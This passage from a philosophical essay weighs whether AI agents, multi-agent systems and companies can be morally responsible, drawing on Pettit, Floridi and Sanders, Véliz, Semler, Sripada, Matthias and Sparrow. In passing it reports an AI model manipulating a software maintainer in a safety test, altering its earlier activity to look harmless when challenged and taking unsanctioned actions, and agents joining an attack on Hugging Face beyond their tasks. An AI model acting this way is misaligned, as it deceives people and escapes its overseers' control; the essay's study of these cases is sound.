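Here p is the probability of having to pay, F is the fine, and G is the expected gain from the offence. Suppose a lender can gain 2 million dollars by skipping a legally required check, and has a one-in-four chance of being fined. The fine must then be more than 8 million dollars. At 10 million dollars, the expected penalty is 2.5 million.

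The fine works because it affects people. Shareholders lose money and may replace the directors, so the directors have a reason to make sure staff carry out the check. Pettit defends corporate responsibility partly on this ground. Bhargava and Velasquez cite John Hasnas, who accepts that such penalties can work but considers them unjust because they make some people suffer for what others did.

Suppose the offender is lending software, and the law lets it hold money and pay its own fines. If its account contains 1 million dollars and nobody else is liable, the expected penalty is at most 250,000 dollars. The owner keeps the 2 million and so has good reason to leave the software as it is. If the owner has to pay the whole fine, she has a reason to correct the software, but then the law deters the owner rather than the software.

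A fine could deter the software itself if the software predicted the fine, counted it as a cost, and chose differently as a result. A program that picks the action with the highest expected score would do this if its designer subtracted expected fines from the score. Skipping the check would then score 2 million dollars minus 2.5 million in expected fines, or −500,000 dollars, so the program would carry out the check. It wouldn't have to suffer or understand why the check matters. But the designer could more simply have programmed it to always carry out the check.

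It is less clear that a fine would influence a current AI agent built on a language model. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, models did no better work when a favourable result would lead to an outcome they preferred. An agent also usually has no record of a fine after the run ends, unless its harness keeps one. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote, suggested that punishing one artificial agent could teach others, given sufficient intelligence. But the others would have to learn of the punishment through their training, instructions or notes, and people still control most of these.

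Deterring something is also different from giving it what it deserves. Bhargava and Velasquez ask what it would mean to hold a self-driving car responsible for killing someone, and whether we should infect it with a virus. They think that the sting is usually important to blame, and that current AI systems can't feel it. A company probably can't feel it either, though its shareholders can. But an AI system's owner can feel it too, so companies and AI systems differ less on this point than they first appear to.

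### AI systems made up of other agents

Bhargava and Velasquez say that AI systems aren't made up of agents, and the parts they mention are motherboards and computer chips. Many current systems have other parts. Mollick's orchestrator starts and instructs other agents, and hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In 2019 Bhargava and Velasquez informally described an AI agent as a human-made device that perceives its environment and makes its own decisions with some intelligence. If software counts as a device, the subordinate agents fit this description, so these systems contain agents or act through them.

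A system of several AI agents might also be a group agent. List observes that computer scientists usually study how the agents in a system interact, and less often ask whether the whole system is an agent. Laukyte leaves these systems out of her comparison because she considers their component agents different from the ones she discusses. But the theory of judgment aggregation applies directly to these systems, because its conditions concern only judgments, not who makes them.

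Suppose three AI agents review each mortgage application, and the lender's policy is to lend if and only if the applicant earns enough and the house is worth its price. If the agents are divided as the bakery's directors were, and the system takes a majority vote on each claim before applying the policy, it will approve a loan that two of the three agents would refuse. Agents that run on the same model with the same information may rarely disagree like this, but agents with different models or tools could often disagree this way.

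These systems weaken Bhargava and Velasquez's argument without refuting it, because most of the reasons Bhargava and Velasquez discuss require members who are people. Shutting down a subordinate agent that did nothing wrong is unjust to it only if it is a moral patient. A penalty for the whole system gives its parts a reason to watch one another only if they care about the penalty. Bhargava and Velasquez therefore need the premise that AI systems contain no moral agents or moral patients. This premise is more plausible, but we can't establish it from a system's structure alone, without first knowing the moral status of the individual AI agents.

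The contrast between the mortgage program and the group also weakens. If engineers replaced the models behind the three reviewers with fairer ones, the system's decisions would change much as a group's decisions change when it gets new members. A biased rule elsewhere in the system could still remain, like the bank's old rule about districts.

### Companies in which AI systems hold positions

Companies also increasingly consist of both people and AI systems. The programme for the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox entitled "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" Before asking about blame, we need to know whether the AI system changes the company's agency.

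An AI system changes little about how a company makes decisions if it only supplies information. When a bakery's head of purchasing uses a program to forecast the price of flour, she still writes the purchasing report and answers questions about it. The change is greater if the company's rules count the system's output as a decision. Suppose a lender sends every loan application below 300,000 dollars to an AI system, whose approval commits the lender and releases the money. On Peter French's account, the lender has decided to make the loan, because its rules determine what counts as its decision, and those rules don't require a person in every position.

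This lender is a problem for Bhargava and Velasquez, who say that neither side in the debate about companies denies that corporate acts can occur only through humans. People wrote the lender's rules and chose the system, but nobody approved this loan or sent the money. The contrast between companies and AI systems is therefore weaker, because some AI systems now act through other agents and some companies act without a person performing the act.

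The company's views may also come to depend on more than what its human members think. A credit committee made up of two managers and an AI system might decide by majority vote whether an applicant earns enough and whether the house is worth its price. When the managers disagree on both questions, the AI system's votes decide both. If the supplier then updates the model, the committee may start refusing applicants it would have accepted a week earlier, although neither manager has changed her mind.

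An AI system can make a company more or less of an agent, depending on how the company uses it. A system that detects contradictions between two departments' forecasts could make the company's judgments more coherent. But if the system applies a standard that nobody at the company can state, the company may lose some of its ability to respond to reasons. Suppose a rejected applicant points out that the decision ignored half her income. If staff can only repeat the system's answer, the company is no longer what Pettit calls "conversable". List uses the term for agents whose actions we can challenge with reasons, much as we would challenge a person's.

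Mixed companies suggest another argument for AI agency. Suppose the lender replaces its staff one at a time with AI systems that do the same jobs equally well. If the lender was an agent because of how it worked, no single replacement seems enough to end its agency, so it would still be an agent when no people were left. But this conclusion applies only to the whole organisation, not to each AI system in it. The argument also assumes that the replacements do equally well at everything that matters. When the bakery's directors saw that their votes were leading to an unwise purchase, someone had to think about which premise to give up. Whether AI systems can replace people in that role is part of what we wanted to find out.

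#### Blaming a mixed group

Velasquez denies that any company can deserve blame, so he would deny it of a mixed company too. But if companies can deserve blame, it is hard to see why giving an AI system a position in one should always prevent this. Suppose the lender's system unfairly refuses applicants from one ethnic group. The lender chose the system, could have tested it, and can stop using it. If its managers receive complaints and keep the system because it is cheap, the case for blaming the lender is about as strong as if a clerk had made the decisions.

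The lender might have an excuse if its supplier had secretly changed the model. Like BP in the example of the mole, it would then have caused harm through something its own decisions didn't control. But this would excuse only the early refusals, because once the pattern was visible in the lender's figures, continuing to use the system would be the lender's decision.

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that a company is excused when its human members are to blame, because those members made it act. If an AI system made the decision and no human member was to blame, the company would not have this excuse. It would then be easier to blame a lender for its software's unfair loan refusals than for identical refusals by its managers. This is hard to accept, which is a further reason to doubt that members who follow a company's procedures force it to act.

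The answer is less clear for a company that has also handed its complaints and reviews to AI systems. The founders may be to blame for setting it up that way, but blaming the company itself assumes that something in it could recognise the refusals as unfair and stop them for that reason. If no person in the company can do this, the company is to blame only if its AI systems can, alone or together.

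## What a morally responsible agent needs

A two-year-old is an intentional agent but not yet a moral agent. She may bite her brother to get a toy truck from him. She bites on purpose, since she has learned that he lets go when it hurts, and if biting failed she would try screaming. Her parents take the truck away and tell her not to bite, but they don't blame her as they would blame an adult.

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma (2009) counts both people and dogs as agents because they perform acts, whereas a tree that grows leaves does not. But dogs, according to Himma, can't deliberate on reasons. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) says that a toddler can act but has no moral concepts. A moral agent doesn't need a correct moral theory, but does need some grasp of wrongness, which probably includes the ability to tell a moral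 rule from a convention. A child who sees biting and eating peas with her fingers as the same kind of offence, because both make her father cross, doesn't have that ability yet.

Children become morally responsible gradually, so there must be cases between no responsibility and full responsibility. Semler's doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for those acts. A five-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong but can hardly stop himself may belong only to the first group.

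### Pettit's conditions

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Pettit gives three conditions for being fit to be held responsible for a choice:

- the choice is morally significant, because some options are morally better than others;
- the agent is able to judge the options in this respect;
- the agent has enough control to act on that judgment.

The last two conditions require the agent to have certain abilities, whether or not it uses them. A man who could have seen that his joke was cruel but didn't stop to think meets both. Pettit exempts an agent from blame if it lacks one of the abilities entirely, as the toddler does. If using the ability would have been hard but possible, as it might be for a nurse at the end of a double shift, the agent has an excuse that reduces the blame.

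Holding someone responsible by criticising her also assumes that she will understand the criticism as a charge of failure, according to Pettit in *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*. If she accepts the charge and offers no excuse, she takes responsibility for what she did.

#### A company

Suppose the bakery now owns the mill, and a doctor reports that flour dust is giving the millers asthma. Extraction fans would cost two months' profit. Whether to buy them is a morally significant choice, even if no one on the board notices. The board can also judge the choice morally, because a director can put "we owe the millers clean air" on the agenda next to the price of the fans. The company would then hold a moral judgment just as it holds the judgment that the mill pays for itself. The company also controls the outcome, since somebody will order the fans if the board votes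 for them.

So the bakery seems to meet all three conditions. The second is the easiest to doubt, because the directors and millers know what it is like to struggle for breath, but the company doesn't. Whether their understanding can count as the company's depends partly on whether moral judgment requires consciousness.

#### A present AI agent

An AI agent easily meets the first condition. When Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a software maintainer in AISI's test, a real person was at risk of being deceived, however the model interpreted the situation.

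A list of abilities that Semler takes from the philosopher Alison Hills shows what the second condition demands. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in her own words, conclude that the act is wrong when given the reason, and give the right reason when told that the act is wrong. She can also make both inferences in similar but not identical cases. A current language model told about the flour dust could probably write acceptable answers to questions testing all these abilities, including questions about a similar case, such as stone dust in a quarry.

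Such answers may not come from a stable judgment. Khan and colleagues found that models change some of their answers about values when only the order of the options or the form of the reply changes. People's survey answers also depend on presentation, but someone who understands why cruelty is wrong should not change her mind because "agree" has moved from the top of the list to the bottom. The result is evidence of unreliable judgment on survey questions, many of which have no obvious answer, but it is weaker evidence about plain cases such as the dust.

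In her thesis, Semler concludes that existing AI systems have only a minimal level of the moral competence that moral agency requires. She also denies that they have mental states, whether we interpret their behaviour or examine their internal representations. She submitted the thesis in January 2025, so her verdict on competence would need to be checked against the agents of 2026. More recently, Mythos 5, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests that it had information about what people would object to. But having this information doesn't require seeing anything wrong with the activity, just as a burglar can wipe off his fingerprints without thinking burglary is wrong.

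The evidence on control is less clear. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. If that recognition could have stopped them, they had the control that Pettit requires and failed to use it. They lacked that control if the recognition had no influence on what they did, and we can't tell from the incident alone which was the case.

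Semler's article describes the relevant ability as regulative control, which means that an agent would have decided differently if different moral reasons had been present. An experiment might test for this. Researchers could repeatedly ask an agent to free disk space, varying only whether a folder contains duplicates or the only photographs of the user's dead father. If the agent spared the photographs without being told to, and did so under different wordings of the task, the moral difference would probably be guiding it. But a trained habit of sparing single copies would produce the same result, so the researchers would also need cases in which the only copy should be deleted, such as a stolen list of passwords.

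The nearest existing evidence is discouraging, since the promise of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the models' work in Zhou and Ackerman's experiments. Those experiments concerned preferences rather than moral judgments, but if a person judged that a thousand lives depended on her essay and wrote it no better, we would wonder whether the judgment motivated her at all.

### Moral agents without minds

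Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid most of these questions by leaving mental states out of the definition. On their account, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

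Whether something counts as an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. For example, a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller might raise the dose when the patient presses a button, lower it at night by itself, and after a few days respond less to a patient who presses constantly. A nurse who sees only the button and the dose can therefore count the pump as an agent. An engineer reading the program sees one fixed rule that updates a stored number, so at her level the pump isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

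Morality then becomes a threshold on what we observe. Suppose the hospital sets a limit of 4 milligrams an hour, and let dₜ be the dose in hour t:

> morally good: dₜ ≤ 4 in every hour
>
> morally evil: dₜ > 4 in at least one hour

A pump that delivers 4.1 milligrams even once is evil by this definition, whatever caused the error. Floridi and Sanders treat animals and organisations the same way. They don't conclude that the pump is to blame, however. Véliz (2021) reports in *Moral zombies* that they call an agent accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of the act, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. This distinction lets an investigator establish that an overdose came from the pump and not from the nurse, without first settling whether pumps have minds.

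The usual objection is that this describes sources of harm rather than wrongdoers. Véliz argues that we can't identify a moral agent first and settle its responsibility later, because calling something a moral agent already treats it as a proper target of praise and blame. The same objection applies to the definition of a good agent, since nobody admires the pump for staying below 4 milligrams. Véliz follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right.

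Floridi and Sanders can answer that they have separated accountability from responsibility and are free to define their terms. *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, which later restates the view, describes moral agents as entities that can perform actions with good or evil impact, and plenty of machines can do that if "action" needs no mental states. But then the phrase "moral agent" has lost the meaning that made people ask whether an AI system is one. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to distinguish computers from human moral agents, and considers whether an agent could rewrite its own program so freely that its designer would no longer be responsible. The pump example also shows how much the account leaves to people. If 4 milligrams is too much for a child, a perfectly "good" pump will harm one, and the fault lies with whoever chose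 the limit.

### Moral zombies

Another view is that the pump can't be a wrongdoer because it feels nothing, and that better reasoning wouldn't change this. The relevant kind of feeling is *phenomenal consciousness*, which a being has if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have toothache. Himma defines a moral agent as something we can properly hold accountable, and *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* examines whether the conditions for this presuppose consciousness. According to Semler, Himma holds that they do, because deliberation and understanding require it.

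Véliz takes her thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, where a zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise for it, and feel nothing throughout. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble such creatures in some of their tasks, such as selecting job candidates. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

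> To act for a moral reason, a being must value something, and only a being that can feel pleasure or pain can value anything. So a being that can feel neither cannot act for moral reasons.

Suppose you ask a moral zombie to get off your foot because it hurts, and it steps off, as a considerate person would. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it was responding to the reason you gave. Feelings also motivate us to act morally. We flinch at the thought of injuring someone because we remember being hurt, whereas an unfeeling system's "values" would be a list of items with numerical weights.

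Some of Véliz's supporting points are out of date. She wrote that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it differently. A user can now sometimes get a language model to drop a plan by pointing out whom it would hurt, and models refuse some requests without being asked to. Véliz could reply that developers trained them to do so, and that the user's words work on them as instructions. Whether that is right depends on her second premise, so the newer behaviour doesn't settle the dispute.

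Semler denies the second premise. She argues that a being without consciousness could have each of the four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. On moral concepts, for example, she distinguishes two ways of thinking about pain. I know my own headache by feeling it, but when someone else has one, I rely on what I know about pain in general: that people want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it affects their behavior. A being with only this general knowledge would still know enough to work out its obligations.

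She adds that moral understanding often goes beyond experience. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Someone who has felt only ordinary sadness shouldn't claim on that basis to understand what depression is like.

These examples don't quite answer Véliz's point. Véliz said only that we need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not that we must have felt the same pain as the victim. Semler admits that everyone in her examples has that sense, so she asks her opponents to explain what this minimum of experience adds.

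They might say that it explains why pain counts against an act at all. An atheist can learn which foods a religion forbids, keep the rules when he has guests, and explain them to others, without seeing anything wrong with pork. Perhaps the zombie knows about cruelty in this way. But the atheist differs from a believer because he doesn't accept the rules, and a believer can accept them without any particular feeling about pork. Semler would say that a nonconscious being could likewise accept that cruelty is wrong and desire that others be well off. Véliz would answer that such a "desire" is only a disposition to act. I think the real disagreement is about what counts as a desire, which also divides Butlin from those who ascribe desires to language agents more freely.

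Véliz also appeals to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy and, in her view, can't appreciate morality. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. If they are not moral agents, then being able to feel isn't sufficient for moral agency, and what they lack may be moral emotion in particular. Semler suggests instead that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that they may fall short of moral agency because of problems governing themselves that don't depend on empathy.

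A separate objection doesn't depend on consciousness. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is. Véliz similarly doubts that anyone could write morality down as a set of rules. A robot with the rule "don't make people cry" would refuse to vaccinate children, and if its programmers added an exception for vaccines, the rule would still fail in other cases. Semler answers that the problem comes from how people program machines, not from a lack of feeling. The objection also applies less directly to language models, which don't work through a list of moral rules, but the reward that developers use in training can also be a poor stand-in for morality.

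### What the requirement implies for companies

Whoever makes consciousness a condition of blame has to say what happens to companies:

> Only conscious beings can deserve blame.
>
> Companies are not conscious.
>
> So companies cannot deserve blame.

A defender of the first premise can accept the conclusion, as Velasquez would. On this view, when the millers fall ill, we should blame the directors who voted against the fans, and "the bakery ought to be ashamed" is only a manner of speaking. The position is consistent, but it leaves nobody to blame if the harm came from the company's procedures and no individual was at fault.

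She could instead deny the second premise. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that materialists should probably regard the United States as conscious. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tentatively argues the opposite. He draws on integrated information theory, a controversial theory that links consciousness to how much information a system carries as a whole, beyond what its parts carry separately. A company might score low on this measure because its directors exchange only a few documents a month, while the cells in each director's brain affect one another constantly. List adds that the result has an implication for the normative status of group agents.

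A third possibility is that companies meet the consciousness requirement through their members. Semler mentions that defenders of the requirement could say this, since a company contains conscious people even if it isn't conscious itself. It would also give a principled reason to blame the bakery and not an AI agent. But a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit's employees voted on the premises one by one and so bought a safety guard that none of them wanted to pay for. If the bakery's board decided to buy the fans in this way, no conscious mind would hold the company's judgment.

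The defender could reply that a conscious person understood each premise, but then the conscious people who wrote a language model's training text would seem to count too. A better reply is that the directors, unlike those people, are still there. When a miller complains, a director can feel the force of the complaint and reopen the matter. On this version, a company that had given all such posts to AI systems could no longer deserve blame, even if its decisions had stayed the same.

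The alternative is to reject the first premise. Kendy Hess argued in 2018 that companies can be moral agents in Kant's sense without being conscious. This fits the Kantian view that we should follow the moral law whatever we happen to feel. A bakery that keeps a costly promise to a supplier because its policy forbids breaking promises acts on a principle, whether or not anyone there would feel guilty about breaking it. A critic could answer that Kant had in mind a being that is aware of the law as binding on it, and that a policy document isn't aware of anything.

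Rejecting the requirement would not make present AI systems moral agents. Semler rejects it and still concludes in her thesis that they fall short, because they lack the other capacities. But someone who blames oil companies for spills can't rule out blaming AI systems merely because they feel nothing. That person needs to name another difference, and Pettit's second and third conditions are the obvious candidates.

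### Whether a reinforcement learner can deserve blame

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada gives a reason, unrelated to consciousness, to doubt that an agent that learns from reward could ever be responsible for what it does. Such an agent needs a reward function, which determines what it seeks for its own sake. Its designer supplies this function or, in an animal, its biology does.

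Suppose the reward function gives 10 points for cheese and nothing for grapes. If the agent knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will always go for the cheese. It can end up with grapes only by accident or because it doesn't know which path leads where. Now suppose the function instead rewards something bad, such as cheating people out of their savings, and gives nothing for treating them fairly. The agent can't knowingly and competently choose to be fair. It also can't learn to want fairness, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. Sripada says that, intuitively, such an agent isn't morally responsible for its bad actions.

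He considers several ways to rescue its responsibility:

- *A bigger world.* Giving the agent more options and longer plans leaves the reward function as it was.
- *Randomness.* If the agent follows what it has learned nine times in ten and does something else the tenth time, it is less predictable, but it doesn't deserve credit for the tenth.
- *A reward for choosing good rewards.* Somebody has to supply this higher-level reward too, and the agent can't revise that one.
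- *Moral reasoning.* A designer could reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, and it might then reason its way out of a selfish principle. But if the designer had rewarded it for serving its own interests, it could follow the same reasoning and have no motive to act on the conclusion.
- *Learning from evidence.* People who start with different beliefs can come to agree if they see enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different aims would come to agree as well. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to what the agent learns about its actions. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we assess beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

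Unlike older arguments against responsibility, Sripada's does not appeal to determinism or claim that we must be responsible for our desires before we can be responsible for acting on them. His argument would also apply to humans if the human mind is fundamentally a reinforcement learner, which he calls an open empirical question.

The argument is weaker where it defines competence by the reward. An agent that treats people fairly when cheating would earn more reward counts as having made a mistake, so by definition no competent agent would treat people fairly in that situation. A boy whose upbringing rewarded him only for loyalty to his gang might find one night that he can't bring himself to rob an old man, and afterwards think he was weak. He made a mistake by the standard he grew up with, but many of us would say that he responded to a good reason without recognising it as one. If that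 is possible, an agent's reward function doesn't fully determine what the agent can deserve credit for.

Compatibilists will also question the intuition. A man who enjoys humiliating waiters may be unable to find kindness attractive, and may never have chosen to be like that. Most of us blame him anyway, because we object to the cruelty itself. Those who share Sripada's intuition will say we blame him only because we suppose he could come to care about waiters, and that we would excuse him if we were certain he couldn't.

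It is also unclear how well the argument fits present AI agents. Developers may have trained an agent partly on rewards, but it usually receives none while it works, and what it learned may differ from what they meant to reward. OpenAI, for example, presumably never intended to reward attacks on other companies. So we can't infer an agent's aims from its reward function, as Sripada's example suggests we can. But this does little to show that the agent is responsible, since it didn't choose the results of its training either.

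### Blaming something that can be copied or retrained

Even if an AI agent met all of Pettit's conditions, we would still have to decide what to blame. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Blaming the model would also cover the 34 runs in which it took no such actions, but we can't reproach the nine runs themselves because they are over. Human twins don't raise this problem, because we blame the twin who did it, and he still exists afterward.

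One answer is that every run shares a disposition to deceive, even if only some act on it. That is a good reason to change the model. But we don't usually blame people for what they would have done in situations they never faced, and many of us might show bad dispositions if someone could put us through the same temptation 43 times.

Punishment is even harder to make sense of. Véliz calls punishing a robot "mere staging", since locking it in a cell deprives it of nothing it values. If she is wrong and a system does value finishing its task, stopping the system would frustrate it. But a developer can start another copy a minute later, with the same settings and no record of the first. It would be odd to describe that copy either as the original system after its punishment or as a new and innocent one.

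Retraining is different from punishment, although it might prevent a repetition more reliably. When we punish a man, we hope he will come to see what was wrong with his act, and we address him as someone able to see it. A drug that removed his cruelty would bypass that understanding, and he would still owe his victims an apology. Retraining is much like the drug, since developers adjust a model's settings until the behaviour stops. The retrained model may have no access to what the earlier version did, and the earlier version may still be running on another company's computers.

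Blame in Pettit's sense is more plausible if it comes while the agent is still on the same run. A user can then tell her agent that it should not have deleted the photographs, and the agent can apologise, restore what it can, and check before deleting anything else. That looks like accepting a charge. We could test this by showing the record of the deletion to a second copy that had no part in it, and telling that copy it was to blame. If it apologised just as readily, we would have to doubt whether the first apology expressed any sense of having deleted the photographs.

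Companies partly solve these problems. The bakery's directors may all retire, but its files, contracts and debts remain, and the millers can present their claim to the same company ten years later. Developers could similarly give an AI agent one continuing memory and a record of its actions that it could not erase, and adopt a rule against running duplicates. It would then be clearer whom a complaint was about, although the agent would still have to understand the complaint. Most AI agents now in use have no such continuity, and their developers and users decide whether to keep a record, start a copy or retrain the model.

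## Who answers when an AI agent causes harm

If present AI agents can't deserve blame, it seems natural to blame the people who built or used them, as we do with ordinary machines. A man who is careless with a candle is to blame if his house burns down, but if the candle explodes while he is using it properly, we blame the manufacturer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines don't fit this arrangement, and that nobody is to blame for some of the harm they cause.

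### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives based on those facts. A machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. It lists what the machine will do in normal use, and an operator who relies on the list accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

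Sometimes neither of them had control. Suppose a NASA technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We don't blame the technician or anyone else, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns as it goes. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can say that she gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable and that he implemented it correctly. The vehicle chose its route partly from experience that it gathered on Mars, which nobody on Earth had put into the program. Matthias's argument is roughly this:

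People are to blame for what a machine does only if they could control and foresee it. The makers and operators of learning machines sometimes can't control or foresee what the machines do, so nobody is to blame for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In a third, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Matthias doesn't think we can close the gap by giving up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the work we now need done.

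#### How much a person has to foresee

The first premise is plausible only if it doesn't require people to foresee the particular event. The owner of a dog that has bitten two postmen can't predict when it will bite a third, but she is to blame if she leaves the gate open. Matthias accepts part of this, since he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. But he sets statistics aside, saying that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors.

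That is true, but people can be careless without having had a guarantee that something would go wrong. Suppose a firm's coding agent wrongly deletes a customer's files in one task out of 2,000, and the firm gives it 10,000 tasks a year. The firm should expect:

> 10,000 × 1/2,000 = 5 deletions a year

If each deletion costs a customer 20,000 dollars, the expected harm is 100,000 dollars a year. Suppose daily backups would cost the firm 5,000 dollars and prevent almost all of that harm. Nobody can foresee which five tasks will go wrong, but a firm that knows these figures and makes no backups is to blame for the losses. Some American courts use a similar comparison. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

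Matthias's explanation of why makers lose control also fits present AI agents imperfectly. The machines he describes keep learning after they are sold, so nobody can test the finished product. Most language models stay fixed while they work, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use. The agent is still hard to predict, because its behaviour depends on the files, web pages and messages it reads. But its developer can find out more about it than the lift's manufacturer could, and so has less excuse for failing to do so.

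Some harms will remain even if everyone takes reasonable care. We could treat these as accidents, like the loss of the vehicle in the sandstorm. Matthias doesn't, because he expects them to become common, and a society that can absorb occasional accidents may not accept frequent ones. We also react differently to an AI agent than to a sandstorm. The agent may choose a route or adopt a plan, so we look for a culprit.

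### Sparrow's war crime

In Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, the missing culprit is a reason not to use the machine at all. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no fault in its orders or its aim. It had a reason, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would cost too much, but not one that could justify the attack. If a human pilot had done this, we would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the pilot's place:

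- *The programmers.* They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- *The commanding officer.* An officer who orders an artillery attack accepts the risk that some shells will miss. But shells don't choose targets. The more freely the aircraft chooses, the less fair Sparrow thinks it is to blame the officer for its choice.
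- *The aircraft.* We can blame something only if we could punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires the ability to suffer. We could destroy the aircraft, but it is hard to imagine it suffering as a result.

He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He argues that we owe it to our enemies to value their lives enough that someone answers for taking them, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. It is therefore wrong, in his view, to use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument.

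The comparison with parents is the weak point in Sparrow's argument. We don't blame parents for what their adult daughter does, because she can answer for it herself, but we do blame them if they leave a four-year-old alone with a loaded gun. Like the four-year-old, Sparrow's aircraft can't answer for what it does. An officer who sends out a weapon that can't understand why surrendering soldiers are protected therefore bears some responsibility, even if the weapon chooses its own targets.

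Sparrow could reply that sending out a dangerous weapon is a different wrong from murdering prisoners. This seems right, but it also makes the gap narrower than his conclusion suggests. Somebody may be to blame for the reckless decision to use the weapon even if no human is to blame for the war crime itself. Whether that is enough for the families is a moral question about war, and Sparrow's argument depends on the answer being no.

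Under the military law of command responsibility, officers are responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it (Human Rights Watch 2015). This standard is hard to meet for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon. But an officer who had read a report on one attack by such a weapon would find it much harder to plead ignorance after the next. A robot may also lack the mental state that makes a killing a crime, and then no subordinate has committed a crime for the officer to prevent.

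### Whether a harm creates blame that someone must carry

Companies can produce the same kind of gap without an AI agent. Suppose flour dust explodes at the bakery's mill and injures two millers. The maintenance team had reduced cleaning to once a week, which was safe at the old level of production. The sales team then doubled production, which would have been safe with daily cleaning. Each team followed the company's procedures and had no reason to know what the other had done.

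Pettit calls the result a responsibility deficit. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, he argues that a company can be fully fit to be held responsible even when its members are not, because they may have excuses that the company lacks. Both teams can plead ignorance, but the bakery had both pieces of information and could have had a procedure for combining them. He concludes that we should hold the company responsible so that the deficit doesn't go unaddressed.

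Bhargava and Velasquez think the idea of a shortfall is confused. Whether something bad happened and whether anyone is to blame for it are always separate questions. An explosion doesn't produce a fixed quantity of blame to distribute, so if the two teams deserve none, it doesn't follow that the company deserves some.

Caulfield and Laufer (2019), in *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law*, make a similar complaint about the whole debate. They say its leading contributors start from the premise that we need to hold companies responsible, then look for a theory of companies that permits it. Patricia Werhane, for example, argued that companies would otherwise be let off "the moral hook". Caulfield and Laufer call this reasoning "topsy-turvy" and question-begging. Any good reasons we may have for wanting companies to be moral agents aren't evidence that they are.

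This is a fair objection to anyone who infers from a harm that something must be guilty of it. It is less damaging to Pettit, who first argues that companies meet his conditions for blame, and then that we should blame them. In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, John Hasnas grants for the sake of argument that companies meet those conditions, but disputes that we should blame them. He argues that blaming companies achieves nothing desirable that we couldn't achieve without it, and conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society.

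For AI agents, Pettit's argument fails at an earlier point, because we have no good evidence that any present AI agent meets his conditions. A harm for which no human is to blame therefore gives us no reason to blame the agent instead. People may strongly want a culprit, as they can after an earthquake, but that doesn't show that there is one.

People who have suffered harm usually also want an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that it won't happen again, none of which requires a culprit. Caulfield and Laufer point out that parents may have to pay for a window their child broke even if they did nothing wrong. Similarly, an employer is liable if an employee mops a floor carelessly and a customer slips, even if the employer trained and supervised the employee with the greatest care. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It may rest on fairness or social policy, but it doesn't depend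 on the employer being a moral agent.

Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee, and the law doesn't treat a robot as capable of negligence, so we can't apply the rule as it stands to a shop with a cleaning robot. Legislators or judges would have to extend it. They could justify doing so on the grounds that the shop profits from the robot and can insure against accidents, without deciding whether the robot is an agent.

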